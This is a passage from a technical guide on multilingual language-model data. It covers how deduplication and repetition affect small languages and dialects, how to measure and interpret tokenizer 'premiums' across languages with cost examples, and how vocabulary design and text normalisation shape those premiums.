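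In a small language, removing duplicates only within each crawl could give a few stable sites great weight. A Bible chapter that stayed online throughout the 96 crawls behind FineWeb2 could appear 96 times as often as a forum post captured once. FineWeb2 instead removes duplicates across all crawls in each language and records the size of each cluster of duplicates.

**Choosing the surviving copy.** FineWeb keeps a random page from each cluster of duplicates, and Alrashed and Orabona keep the first one processed. The Japanese project keeps the newest, so fewer than 20% of its pages collected around 2020 survived.

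The choice can also favour one variety of a language over another. In *Language Models on a Diet*, Ljubešić, Suchomel and colleagues (2024) deduplicated Croatian, Bosnian, Montenegrin and Serbian text together, paragraph by paragraph, and kept the first version processed. They list the Croatian crawl first. If they processed the crawls in that order, a paragraph that was nearly the same on Croatian and Serbian sites survived only in its Croatian form. This mattered little for them because they wanted one model for all four languages, but it would distort a corpus later split by language. An older collection in these languages shrank from 8.39 billion words to 3.82 billion, mainly because it overlapped with the newer crawls. They do not report how much text each language lost.

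No study seems to have tested directly whether deduplication removes dialect writing more often than standard writing. Based on the formula, the risk seems concentrated in texts that differ very little. FineWeb2's settings match two long versions of a text about 96% of the time if one word in 50 differs, but about 0.2% of the time if one word in ten does. A story written throughout in African American Language is therefore unlikely to be removed as a duplicate of a standard English version, but a lightly adapted regional edition could be.

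### Whether small languages should lose repeats

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, removed duplicates only from languages with more than 100,000 documents left after cleaning. This exempted almost half of their 167 languages, which they justified as a way to promote smaller languages. Among the larger languages, the share of documents that MinHash removed varied widely:

| Language | Documents before MinHash | Removed |
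|---|---|---|
| Bangla | 13.8 million | 4% |
| Hindi | 22.0 million | 6% |
| English | 3,587 million | 8% |
| Chinese | 258 million | 14% |
| Thai | 26.2 million | 16% |
| Hebrew | 5.9 million | 19% |

These figures cannot show whether the Hebrew web contains more duplicate text than the Bangla web or whether the same settings detect a larger share of its duplicates. Someone would have to read the removed pages to find out.

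Small languages have little text to lose, which is an argument for exempting them from deduplication. Near-copies can contain unique sentences, and official notices may be among the few examples of modern formal writing in a language. But repeats can also crowd out other text. Most of FineWeb2's smaller corpora already consist largely of scripture or Wikipedia pages, and keeping every copy would further reduce the small share that comes from blogs and news sites.

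Developers can also choose an approach between these extremes. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a corpus of European Portuguese, describes software that can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster. Developers can then remove empty templates, keep near-copies that add something, and decide separately how often the model should see each text.

### What FineWeb2 found

In the stage-by-stage tests by Penedo and colleagues, deduplication generally helped. The benefit varied greatly between languages, with no visible link to how much text each language had.

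They then added a step called rehydration, which repeats some of the surviving documents. It uses the later quality filters to estimate which cluster sizes contain the best text. The cluster size from which the filters remove the smallest share of documents gets a weight of 10, so each of those documents appears ten times in the training data. Any cluster size with a removal rate above the overall average gets a weight of 1, and the rest get weights in between. For example, if the filters remove 40% of all documents but only 20% of those with five copies, the lowest rate for any cluster size, documents with five copies get a weight of 10. A cluster size with a 30% removal rate gets about 5 or 6.

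In most languages the team checked, the filters removed unusually large shares of the pages with no copies and of those with the most copies, so moderately repeated pages received the highest weights. An earlier English corpus, TxT360, gave its highest weight to documents with more than 1,000 copies, but Penedo and colleagues found that such documents were generally of lower quality. Rehydration improved the models, including in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

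However, rehydration can magnify any bias in the filters. A personal story in a dialect probably has no copies, so it would usually appear once in the training data, while a widely reposted press release could appear ten times, even if both pass every filter.

Alrashed and Orabona used copies as a sign of quality more directly, by keeping only documents that appeared in at least two corpora. In Arabic, a model trained on these documents scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the best single corpus. But this rule discarded about 80% of the tokens in each language, and it favours text that several teams' filters accept. The best single Arabic corpus was also one of the least duplicated, with 94% of its documents remaining after deduplication against the others, so text that only one team kept can be very good.

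### What happened when researchers cleaned Wikipedia

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues removed text in the wrong script, exact copies and near-copies (found with MinHash) from every non-English Wikipedia. The MinHash step alone removed 28% of the articles but only 8% of the characters, because most of the removed articles were short. Many came from bots that create thousands of articles from a template. MinHash removed 80% of the 6.1 million articles in the Wikipedia for Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "reference".

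The team then trained small models on the original and cleaned versions in 50 languages and tested how well they identified a text's topic. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for Cebuano improved by 12%, but the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, fell by 0.12 after cleaning removed 54% of the edition's 13,000 articles. The difference suggests that removing most of the templates from a large edition does not hurt a model's performance, but may do so when the edition is small.

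Two further experiments complicate that conclusion. Models trained on the same number of random articles scored substantially lower on average than those trained on the cleaned version, so cleaning did select better articles. When the team started from XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, the cleaned Acehnese text raised the score by 0.08. A model that has already learned from other languages may need less text and benefit more from removing templates. The experiments combined deduplication with script filtering, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

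### How often a model can reuse text

For a language with little text, developers usually train on the same documents several times. In *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages?*, Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2026) went further. They took a corpus of about 6.6 million words in some 25 varieties of Nahuatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, and copied it up to 30 times. The researchers trained word embeddings on each version and compared the resulting rankings of similar sentences with those of native speakers.

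| Method | Original corpus | Best result | Copies at best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.459 | 0.495 | 10 |
| Word2Vec | 0.357 | 0.483 | 22 |
| GloVe | 0.209 | 0.216 | 6 |

The test used only 30 reference sentences, and the researchers picked the best number of copies on that same test, which probably overstates the gains. The results also provide little evidence about large language models, which learn differently. They don't justify leaving duplicates in web data either, because those duplicates give some texts far more weight than others, while copying the whole corpus keeps every text's share the same.

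Research on language models supports this distinction. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that concentrating repeats on fewer documents made models worse, even when the total amount of repetition stayed the same. Spreading the repeats evenly did much less harm. A second pass through a corpus was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. They estimate the number of passes at which repeated text is worth half as much as new text, on average, as:

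R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model. The limit is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. With a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at two billion.

These results refine an older rule of thumb from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), whose *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text and that gains faded quickly after about 16. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) cites this work to support its own cap of six passes for small languages. But *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that larger corpora can be repeated more times, so a rule based on them may allow too many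 passes over a small one.

Scarce text can be repeated more times when it is mixed with text in another language. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed small amounts of German, French or Swahili with plentiful English. Models could reuse the scarce text 15 to 20 times before their predictions in that language got worse, because the English kept supplying new material. In another experiment, on English alone, a filter that kept the top 10% of pages gave better results after long training than repeating the smaller selection from a filter that kept only the top 1%. For a small language, this suggests loosening earlier filters before relying on heavy repetition.

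### How to check deduplication

A builder should record both the documents and the tokens lost in each language, because the two losses can differ as much as they did for Wikipedia. If one language loses far more or far less than similar ones, the builder should first check how the program splits that language's text into words.

Speakers should then read a random sample of the clusters of duplicates, comparing the surviving page with the removed ones. The sample should include some of the largest clusters and some whose pages only just matched. For each cluster, the reader should note whether the removed pages were in a different dialect or contained anything the surviving page lacks. Where a cluster contains several language labels, the builder should count how often each language's copy survives. If the larger language's copy nearly always survives, the builder should deduplicate each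 language separately.

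## Measuring how many tokens each language needs

After deduplication, the tokenizer converts the corpus into tokens. A language's token premium is its token count relative to English for the same content. Researchers can measure it with only a tokenizer and some translated text, without running the model.

Two papers established the measure. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 tokenizers on the same sentences in 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many tokens as English. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) estimated that, because OpenAI charges by the token, a Telugu speaker in India might pay five times as much as an English speaker for equivalent use.

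### How to measure a premium

The first requirement is parallel text. Researchers mostly use one of three collections:

| Text | Contents | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | About 2,000 sentences from Wikimedia sites | 200 languages and varieties | Encyclopedic style |
| NTREX-128 | 1,997 sentences from 123 English news documents | 128 translations | Lacks many regional languages |
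| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | About 1,750 words in English | About 390 languages | One short legal document |

The tester then runs every sentence through the tokenizer and divides the totals:

premium = (tokens in all the translated sentences) / (tokens in all the English sentences)

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "Have a great day!" into five tokens and the Italian "Vi auguro una buona giornata!" into nine, a ratio of 1.8. Over all of FLORES-200, the ratio of Italian to English tokens is 1.64, so a single sentence is a poor guide to the overall ratio.

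Some researchers calculate a ratio for each sentence and average the ratios, which gives short sentences too much weight. Suppose one sentence takes 4 tokens in English and 12 in another language, while a longer one takes 40 and 60. The two ratios average 2.25, but the totals are 44 and 72, a premium of 1.64. Providers charge for the total, so the second figure predicts the bill. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) and *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) both average the ratios, so their figures are not strictly comparable with figures calculated from totals.

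The count should leave out any tokens that the software adds around the text. Claude's tokenizer is private, so Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted the NTREX sentences by sending them one at a time to Anthropic's free token-counting service. The service added seven tokens to each message, or about 14,000 over the whole collection. Without subtracting them, Serval would have measured a French premium of about 1.39 instead of 1.45.

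Software can store an accented letter such as "ế" as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate accents, so the tester should convert all text to the same form before counting.

Finally, the tester should calculate an interval to show how much the result depends on the choice of text. Serval's program drew 123 documents at random from the 123 in NTREX, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the premium. It did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of results, which was 1.44 to 1.47 for French on Claude. Drawing whole documents matters because sentences from the same article resemble each other. When Serval drew sentences or short blocks instead, the intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. Even a correct interval applies only to similar text, in this case translated news.

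### Premiums in 2026

Three sets of measurements from late 2026 cover many of the tokenizers now in use. Serval used NTREX. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) used FLORES-200 for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration in 31 languages. In the table, o200k is the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

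| Language | Premium on o200k | Lowest measured | Highest measured | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) | Serval |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) | Serval |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) | Serval |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 1.14 (Sarvam-1) | 4.78 (GPT-4) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 1.07 (Sarvam-1) | 5.04 (GPT-4) | Arimbur and colleagues |
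| Odia | 5.01 | 1.43 (Sarvam-30B) | 12.93 (Mistral) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Santali | 13.72 | 1.81 (Sarvam-30B) | 13.72 (o200k) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Guarani | 2.11 | 1.61 (Tucano) | 2.67 (Pythia) | Câmara |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 3.83 (Qwen 2.5) | 10.02 (Pythia) | Câmara |

Premiums are common even among widely spoken languages. French needs more tokens than English on all seven tokenizers that Serval compared, yet on every tokenizer for which Serval counted all 124 translations, French is among the 24 that need the fewest tokens. The median translation has a premium between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Chinese needs fewer tokens than French on six of the seven tokenizers, including Claude's, where Chinese has a premium of 1.15.

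OpenAI's move from GPT-4's tokenizer to o200k, which has twice as large a vocabulary, helped some languages far more than others. The premium for Hindi fell from 4.78 to 1.57, and the premium for Odia, an Indian language with its own script, fell from 12.48 to 5.01. But the premium for Santali, which millions of people in eastern India speak, rose from 12.76 to 13.72 for text in its Ol Chiki script.

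Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Serval works at Baracoda and presents a French tokenizer in the same paper. Arimbur and colleagues have trained a tokenizer at their company, Havon AI, and Câmara founded a firm that is designing one. But anyone can repeat the counts, because all the tokenizers in the table are public and a tokenizer splits the same text the same way every time. The results also agree fairly well across different texts. On o200k, the three teams measured Hindi at 1.57, 1.61 and 1.53. For Bengali, Roy and colleagues, who work at universities, found 1.56 in programming lessons, compared with 1.72 in FLORES-200 and 1.69 in the Universal Declaration.

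Figures for a standard language don't apply to its dialects, which rarely have parallel text. Petrov and colleagues found parallel text for Swiss German dialects and ran it through a tokenizer built for German. The dialects needed from 1.38 (Zürich) to 1.59 (Bern) times as many tokens as standard German, while English needed only 1.35 times as many. On a tokenizer built for Arabic, Arabic dialects needed between 0.91 and 1.17 times as many tokens as Standard Arabic. Petrov and colleagues think this tokenizer's training text included dialect writing, and that the Arabic dialects may also be closer to Standard Arabic than Swiss German is to standard German.

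### Whether the newest models use newer tokenizers

Companies often keep a tokenizer for several generations of models, because replacing it means retraining at least part of the model. According to Arimbur and colleagues, OpenAI's software assigns o200k to both GPT-4o and GPT-5. They also compared the published files for DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models and found the same vocabulary. Serval found identical counts for Mistral's older and newer tokenizer files. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reuses the vocabulary of Kimi K2, according to the docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a third-party library.

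Meta also enlarged its tokenizer's vocabulary, from 128,000 entries to about 200,000 for Llama 4. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured token counts in 20 African languages and found that the change cut the number of tokens for Amharic and Tigrinya, relative to English, by nearly two-thirds.

Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and said that the same input could produce up to about 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, believes this was the first time a Claude model had changed tokenizer. The same text also takes about 30% more tokens in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor. Willison notes that Sonnet 5's standard price per token stayed the same, so the cost of processing a document went up.

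None of these measurements covers OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4. Builders should therefore count tokens with the exact model their product will use, and recount whenever the model changes.

### What a premium costs

When a provider charges by the token, a premium raises the price of the same service by the same proportion. Arimbur and colleagues give the example of a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the chats cost $600 a month, or INR 56,640.

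| Language of the chats | Premium | Monthly cost in rupees |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 56,640 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 89,145 |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 102,829 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 283,601 |

These estimates assume that the bot replies in the customer's language and that support chats have the same premium as FLORES-200. Many bots send fixed English instructions with every message, and these cost the same whatever language the customer uses. If such instructions made up half the input, the Marathi bot would cost 1.68 times as much as the English one, rather than 1.82 times.

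The choice of model can affect cost more than the premium does. On DeepSeek's cheaper model, the Marathi bot costs three times as much as the English one, but its monthly cost of INR 20,384 is a fifth of what it would be on GPT-4o. Buyers choosing between models should compare the cost of the same documents on each, because a premium only compares languages on one model.

Customers also wait longer, because a model generates its reply one token at a time. At 50 tokens per second, the bot's 400-token English reply takes 8 seconds. The Marathi version has about 726 tokens and takes 14.5 seconds.

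A premium also reduces how much text a model can handle at once, because the context window, the most text a model can process in one request, is limited in tokens. French needs 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as English, so a 128,000-token window holds as much French text as about 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English. In 2023, when ChatGPT's limit was 4,096 tokens, Ahia and colleagues wanted to show it worked examples of news summaries before asking for a new one. Most test articles in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one example. Windows are now much larger, so the limit mainly affects long documents and long sessions.

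Long sessions can also make the price difference larger than the premium. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may resend the whole history at every step. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for requests of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 per million for longer ones. Serval simulated a session in which each step added 5,000 tokens in English or 7,050 in French, using the premium of 1.41 from Google's Gemma 3.

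| Steps completed | Total cost in English | Total cost in French | Extra cost of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $4.06 | $5.72 | 41% |
| 40 | $8.20 | $17.40 | 112% |
| 80 | $56.60 | $85.64 | 51% |

The French session passes the threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those points, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the corresponding English step. The simulation leaves out the cost of the agent's output and any discount for text the provider has already processed. The effect depends on Google's two-level price, so it wouldn't occur with a provider that charges the same rate at every length.

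### When the ratio misleads

A tokenizer can have a low premium because it uses too many tokens for English. Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English text. Arimbur and colleagues correct for this by dividing every tokenizer's count by GPT-4o's English count, which raises the Marathi figure to 1.25.

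The correction makes a larger difference for Claude, whose tokenizer turns the English NTREX text into about 84,000 tokens, while the other six tokenizers in Serval's comparison produce 52,000 to 54,000. The next table applies the correction to Serval's counts for another set of 1,000 parallel sentences.

| Tokenizer | English tokens | French tokens | Premium | French tokens divided by o200k's English tokens |
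|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k | 22,999 | 29,826 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 | 23,219 | 35,162 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| Claude | 36,578 | 52,059 | 1.42 | 2.26 |

Claude's tokenizer splits the same French sentences into 48% more tokens than Llama 3's does, even though it is fairer to French by the usual measure. French text therefore fills a context window of the same size sooner with Claude. It doesn't necessarily cost more to process, because each company sets its own price per token.

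The premium can also grow when every language needs fewer tokens. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) tested tokenizers for English and several Southeast Asian languages. As the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 entries, token counts fell most for English, so the gap between English and the other languages widened by 36%. Anyone who reports a premium should therefore also report the token counts.

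Some tokenizers replace any text they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token, which discards the content but can make the tokenizer look efficient. Câmara left out results for non-Latin scripts after finding that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaced up to half of the text in them this way. Petrov and colleagues excluded any language in which more than 10% of the characters became unknown tokens, which removed 42% of the languages for Google's FlanT5. The highest premium among the rest was 3.41, so FlanT5 would seem much fairer than GPT-4's tokenizer to a reader who didn't know about the exclusions.

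An unusually low token count relative to English is often a sign that a tokenizer can't represent a language's text. Churchill and Skiena report that the multilingual version of BERT, an older Google model, needs less than half as many tokens for Shan as for English, whereas GPT-2's tokenizer needs 19 times as many. BERT's tokenizer replaces a whole word with one unknown token if it can't represent part of the word, so most of the Shan text is probably being lost.

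Part of a premium comes from the translation rather than the tokenizer. The French version of NTREX has 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and Mistral's tokenizer uses 1.11 times as many tokens per character in French, which multiply to give its premium of 1.31. Even a tokenizer that used the same number of tokens per character in both languages would have a premium of 1.18 on this text. The translator's wording also affects the premium. Câmara measured two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration with the same tokenizer and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15, so differences of a few hundredths between languages mean little.

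One of Câmara's stranger results is a premium of 4.45 for Vietnamese on GPT-4's tokenizer. Petrov and colleagues found a premium of 2.45 on the same tokenizer. Câmara's Vietnamese file probably stored accents separately from their letters, which may explain the higher figure. On Qwen 2.5, whose tokenizer combines letters and accents before splitting the text, Câmara's figure is only 1.47.

Some studies compare languages by fertility, the average number of tokens per word, instead of total tokens. This is misleading because some languages, such as Greenlandic, express much more in a word than English does. Somide divides each language's fertility by that of English and treats the result as the extra cost, which gives 2.26 for Zulu on o200k. But Zulu also often uses one word where English needs several, so a Zulu translation has fewer words, and Câmara's count of total tokens gave a premium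 of only 1.62. The two used different texts, which may account for some of the difference, but Somide's cost estimates for Zulu are probably too high. Fertility is still a fair way to compare tokenizers on the same text. Somide's Amharic text takes 8.97 tokens per word on o200k and 3.04 on Google's Gemma 4, so Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens.

Parallel text may also differ from what people write. Roy and colleagues used 120 short texts about fixing Python programs, in which Bengali speakers normally keep some English terms. The longest texts averaged 1.50 times as many tokens as English, while those written mostly in Bengali script averaged 1.79 times as many. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters and mix in English words. On social media posts written this way, Arimbur and colleagues measured a ratio to English of 1.28 on o200k, compared with 1.57 for formal Hindi in its own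 script. The effect of switching scripts also depends on the tokenizer. Converting Hindi text to Latin letters cut the number of tokens by 60% on GPT-4's tokenizer but raised it by 76% on Sarvam-1's. A builder should add a few hundred translated messages from real users to any standard collection.

### Why premiums differ

Most current tokenizers apply byte-pair encoding to bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than letters. The usual encoding, UTF-8, stores an English letter in one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter in two, and a Chinese, Hindi or Burmese character in three. If the vocabulary has few entries for a script, text in that script stays close to one token per byte. One Shan word for "you" has four characters and therefore 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, whereas the English word "you" is one token.

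Removing the learned vocabulary doesn't make token counts equal across languages. Google's ByT5 reads raw bytes, and Petrov and colleagues found that it still needs 3.94 times as many tokens for Shan as for the same text in English, and 0.87 times as many for Cantonese.

The most extreme premiums come mainly from the vocabulary. Bengali and Odia are related languages whose scripts both use three bytes per character, but on o200k their premiums are 1.72 and 5.01. On Sarvam-30B, which has a larger vocabulary built for Indian languages, they are 1.21 and 1.43. If Odia were inherently hard to compress, no tokenizer could bring its token count this close to that of English.

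English also benefits from appearing in other languages' training text. On a tokenizer built for French, Petrov and colleagues measured premiums relative to French of 1.20 for English, 1.59 for Catalan and 1.58 for Haitian Creole, although the last two are much closer to French. They attribute English's lower premium to the amount of English in documents in other languages.

Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unequal amounts of training text fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*. They trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers across 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text for each language. Even when the algorithm and vocabulary size were the same, the number of tokens for the same FLORES-200 content varied widely between languages. Ahia and colleagues had found something similar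 with tokenizers trained on translations of the same text, so differences in subject matter can't be the whole explanation either.

Arnett and colleagues then tested several possible causes:

- **Training text.** Tokenizers did better when their training text resembled the test text. But retraining them on translated text, for seven of the languages that needed the most tokens, changed the counts by only about 1% on average.
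- **Spaces between words.** Standard tokenizers never join text across a space, so a common phrase such as "of the" always takes at least two tokens. Languages use different numbers of spaces for the same content. Allowing tokens to cross spaces reduced both the number of tokens and the gaps between languages.
- **Vocabulary size.** A larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in general but didn't significantly narrow the gaps. Choosing a different size for each language did.
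- **Length and encoding.** After these changes, languages still differed because some need more characters for the same content and some scripts need more bytes per character.

With a vocabulary of about 65,000 entries, the three strongest predictors (similarity of the training text, average token length and the share of spaces) together explained only 30% of the variation between languages. Each of these tokenizers also covered a single language, whereas in a commercial tokenizer dozens of languages have to share one vocabulary. A developer who gives every language equal amounts of training text should therefore still expect some languages to need more tokens than others, and has to measure the difference for each language.

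## Choosing a vocabulary and text normalisation

A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed number of entries, so an entry used for Tamil cannot be used for French. Developers decide which languages get the entries when they choose the tokenizer's training text, the method for picking merges, and the rules that rewrite and split text before merging.

### How much of each language to include

A language may get most of the benefit from a modest share of the tokenizer's training text. Serval trained tokenizers on French and English debates from the European Parliament, varying the share of French while keeping the vocabulary at 50,000 entries and the training text at 48 million bytes. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17.

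Raising the share of French from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. This lowered the premium to about 1.10, but roughly three-fifths of the apparent improvement came from English needing more tokens. The most French-heavy mix had a premium of about 0.75, again with an increase in English tokens.

The 25% figure isn't a general recommendation, because French and English share an alphabet and many words, and at most four languages can each make up a quarter of the text.

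For larger sets of languages, developers usually start from the amount of web text in each language and reduce the differences. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, raise each amount to the power of 1/3.3 and use the results as relative shares. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another then gets a share only about eight times as large.

Another option, which Churchill and Skiena suggest in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, is to take the number of native speakers into account. They argue that people probably prefer to use a chatbot in their first language, even if they publish online in English. Counting speakers would help Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which have many speakers and comparatively little web text, but do little for languages with few speakers.

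### Vocabularies built for particular languages

A vocabulary designed for one group of languages can fail badly on neighbouring languages. The table shows premiums that Arimbur and colleagues measured on two tokenizers for Indian languages and on OpenAI's o200k.

| | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B | o200k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 68,096 | 262,144 | 200,019 |
| Marathi | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.82 |
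| Hindi | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Urdu | 7.41 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 11.78 | 1.81 | 13.72 |
| Hindi in Latin letters, relative to its own script | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.08 |

Hindi and Urdu are similar in speech, but Urdu is written in an Arabic-based script, and Sarvam-1 uses 6.5 times as many tokens for it as for Hindi. The model also uses more tokens for Hindi when it is typed in Latin letters.

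Sarvam-30B avoids the worst of these gaps with a vocabulary almost four times as large. A larger vocabulary makes a model bigger, because the model stores a list of numbers for every entry. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, stores 2,048 numbers for each of about 128,000 entries, which makes some 262 million numbers in a model with little more than a billion. A vocabulary the size of Sarvam-30B's would double that 262 million.

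Serval's French tokenizer involves a similar trade-off. On translated news, it needs 13% fewer tokens for French and 5% fewer for English than a Mistral tokenizer of the same size, but 30% more for Spanish, 38% more for German and about twice as many for Chinese. It might suit a company whose customers all write in French or English, but it would be a poor default for a European public service.

Câmara reports that a local vocabulary can also help languages it wasn't built for. Tucano's vocabulary was designed around Portuguese, yet its premium is lower than o200k's for both Guarani (1.61 compared with 2.11) and Quechua (1.21 compared with 1.59). Câmara suggests that spelling conventions shared with Portuguese may partly explain this.

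However, these premiums are relative to Tucano's own token count for English, which is 1.56 times its count for Portuguese. By Câmara's figures, Guarani takes fewer tokens on Tucano than on o200k only if Tucano encodes Portuguese in at least 27% fewer tokens than o200k does. That would be a much larger saving than Serval achieved for French. The low premiums may therefore mostly reflect Tucano's inefficient encoding of English, and Guarani speakers may gain little or nothing. Tucano is also unsuitable for most non-Latin scripts because it produces many unknown tokens.

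### Picking merges for the worst-off language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding counts pairs across all the training text, so languages with the most text win most of the merges. Foroutan and colleagues changed this rule in a method they call parity-aware BPE:

1. Split the training text in every language into single bytes.
2. Apply the merges chosen so far to a small parallel text, and count the tokens in each language.
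3. Find the language that needs the most tokens.
4. In that language's training text, find the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens.
5. Add that pair to the vocabulary, join it wherever it occurs in any language, and return to step 2.

The token counts in this example are invented.

| Merges so far | English | Hindi | Marathi | Tamil | Next merge comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 41,200 | 41,250 | 41,300 | Tamil |
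| 20,001 | 30,000 | 41,200 | 41,250 | 41,180 | Marathi |
| 20,002 | 30,000 | 41,130 | 41,140 | 41,180 | Tamil |

The Marathi merge also helps Hindi because the two share a script. English gets no merges of its own until the other languages catch up.

Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. Twice the coefficient is the average gap between two randomly chosen languages, as a share of the average token count. With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, their method cut the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007, so the average gap fell from about 13% to 1.4%. The average number of tokens hardly changed.

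The method was less effective with 60 languages sharing a vocabulary of the same size, in tests that also used different training text.

| Method, with 60 languages | Gini coefficient | Average tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 0.144 | 45.0 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 0.083 | 47.2 |
| Hybrid | 0.100 | 45.7 |
| Hybrid with a limit on repeated choices | 0.116 | 45.0 |

The hybrid picks the first half of its merges in the ordinary way and the second half by the parity rule. The limit keeps one language from being given more and more merges after they stop helping it, for example because most of its words are already single tokens. Builders can therefore choose how much efficiency to give up for equality.

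To check for harm, the researchers trained models with three billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. The hybrid tokenizer gave higher average scores than ordinary BPE in 14 languages and lower scores in six, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. They didn't test a model with the full parity-aware version, which makes the largest changes to the vocabulary.

The method needs only a little parallel text. With 100 sentences per language, the Gini coefficient for 30 languages was still 0.014. The method also needs training text with language labels, so mistakes in language identification can lead to the wrong merges. It does not protect a dialect without its own parallel text, because the program never counts that dialect as the worst-off language.

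### Rewriting text before tokenizing it

Many tokenizers first normalise text, converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, the Vietnamese letter "ế" takes three bytes as a single character and five as an "e" with two separate accents. A tokenizer trained on one form may break the other into small pieces.

This affects a lot of Vietnamese text because, as *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) explains, a letter can carry both a diacritic and a tone mark. NFC normalisation combines letters and accents where it can. It is a sensible default because readers see no difference, but software that must return exactly the same bytes cannot use it.

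A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylised characters with plain ones. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) tested its effect with 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. When they rewrote English questions in decorative Unicode characters, accuracy fell by 53% on average, but by only 11% for the model whose tokenizer, taken from Meta's multilingual model XGLM, applies NFKC. That model can't read or write the original styling, though, and NFKC also turns "x²" into "x2", which changes the meaning of a formula.

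Lowercasing saves vocabulary entries by treating "House" and "house" as the same word, but it removes information that some languages depend on, such as the difference between German "Weg" (path) and "weg" (away). English lowercasing rules can also produce the wrong word in Turkish, which has both a dotted and a dotless "i". They turn "ILIK" (lukewarm) into "ilik" (marrow) instead of "ılık". A model that writes text for people needs to keep capital letters.

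### Where the tokenizer may cut

Before merging, most tokenizers split text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation. No token can cross the boundary between two chunks, however common the combination is, so adding training text can't fix a bad splitting rule.

Arnett and colleagues cite research showing that common rules cut Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala text into units smaller than a written character. Many Hindi vowels, for example, are written as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode does not class these signs as letters. A rule that groups letters and treats everything else as punctuation cuts "हिन्दी" ("Hindi") into six chunks, so the word takes at least six tokens.

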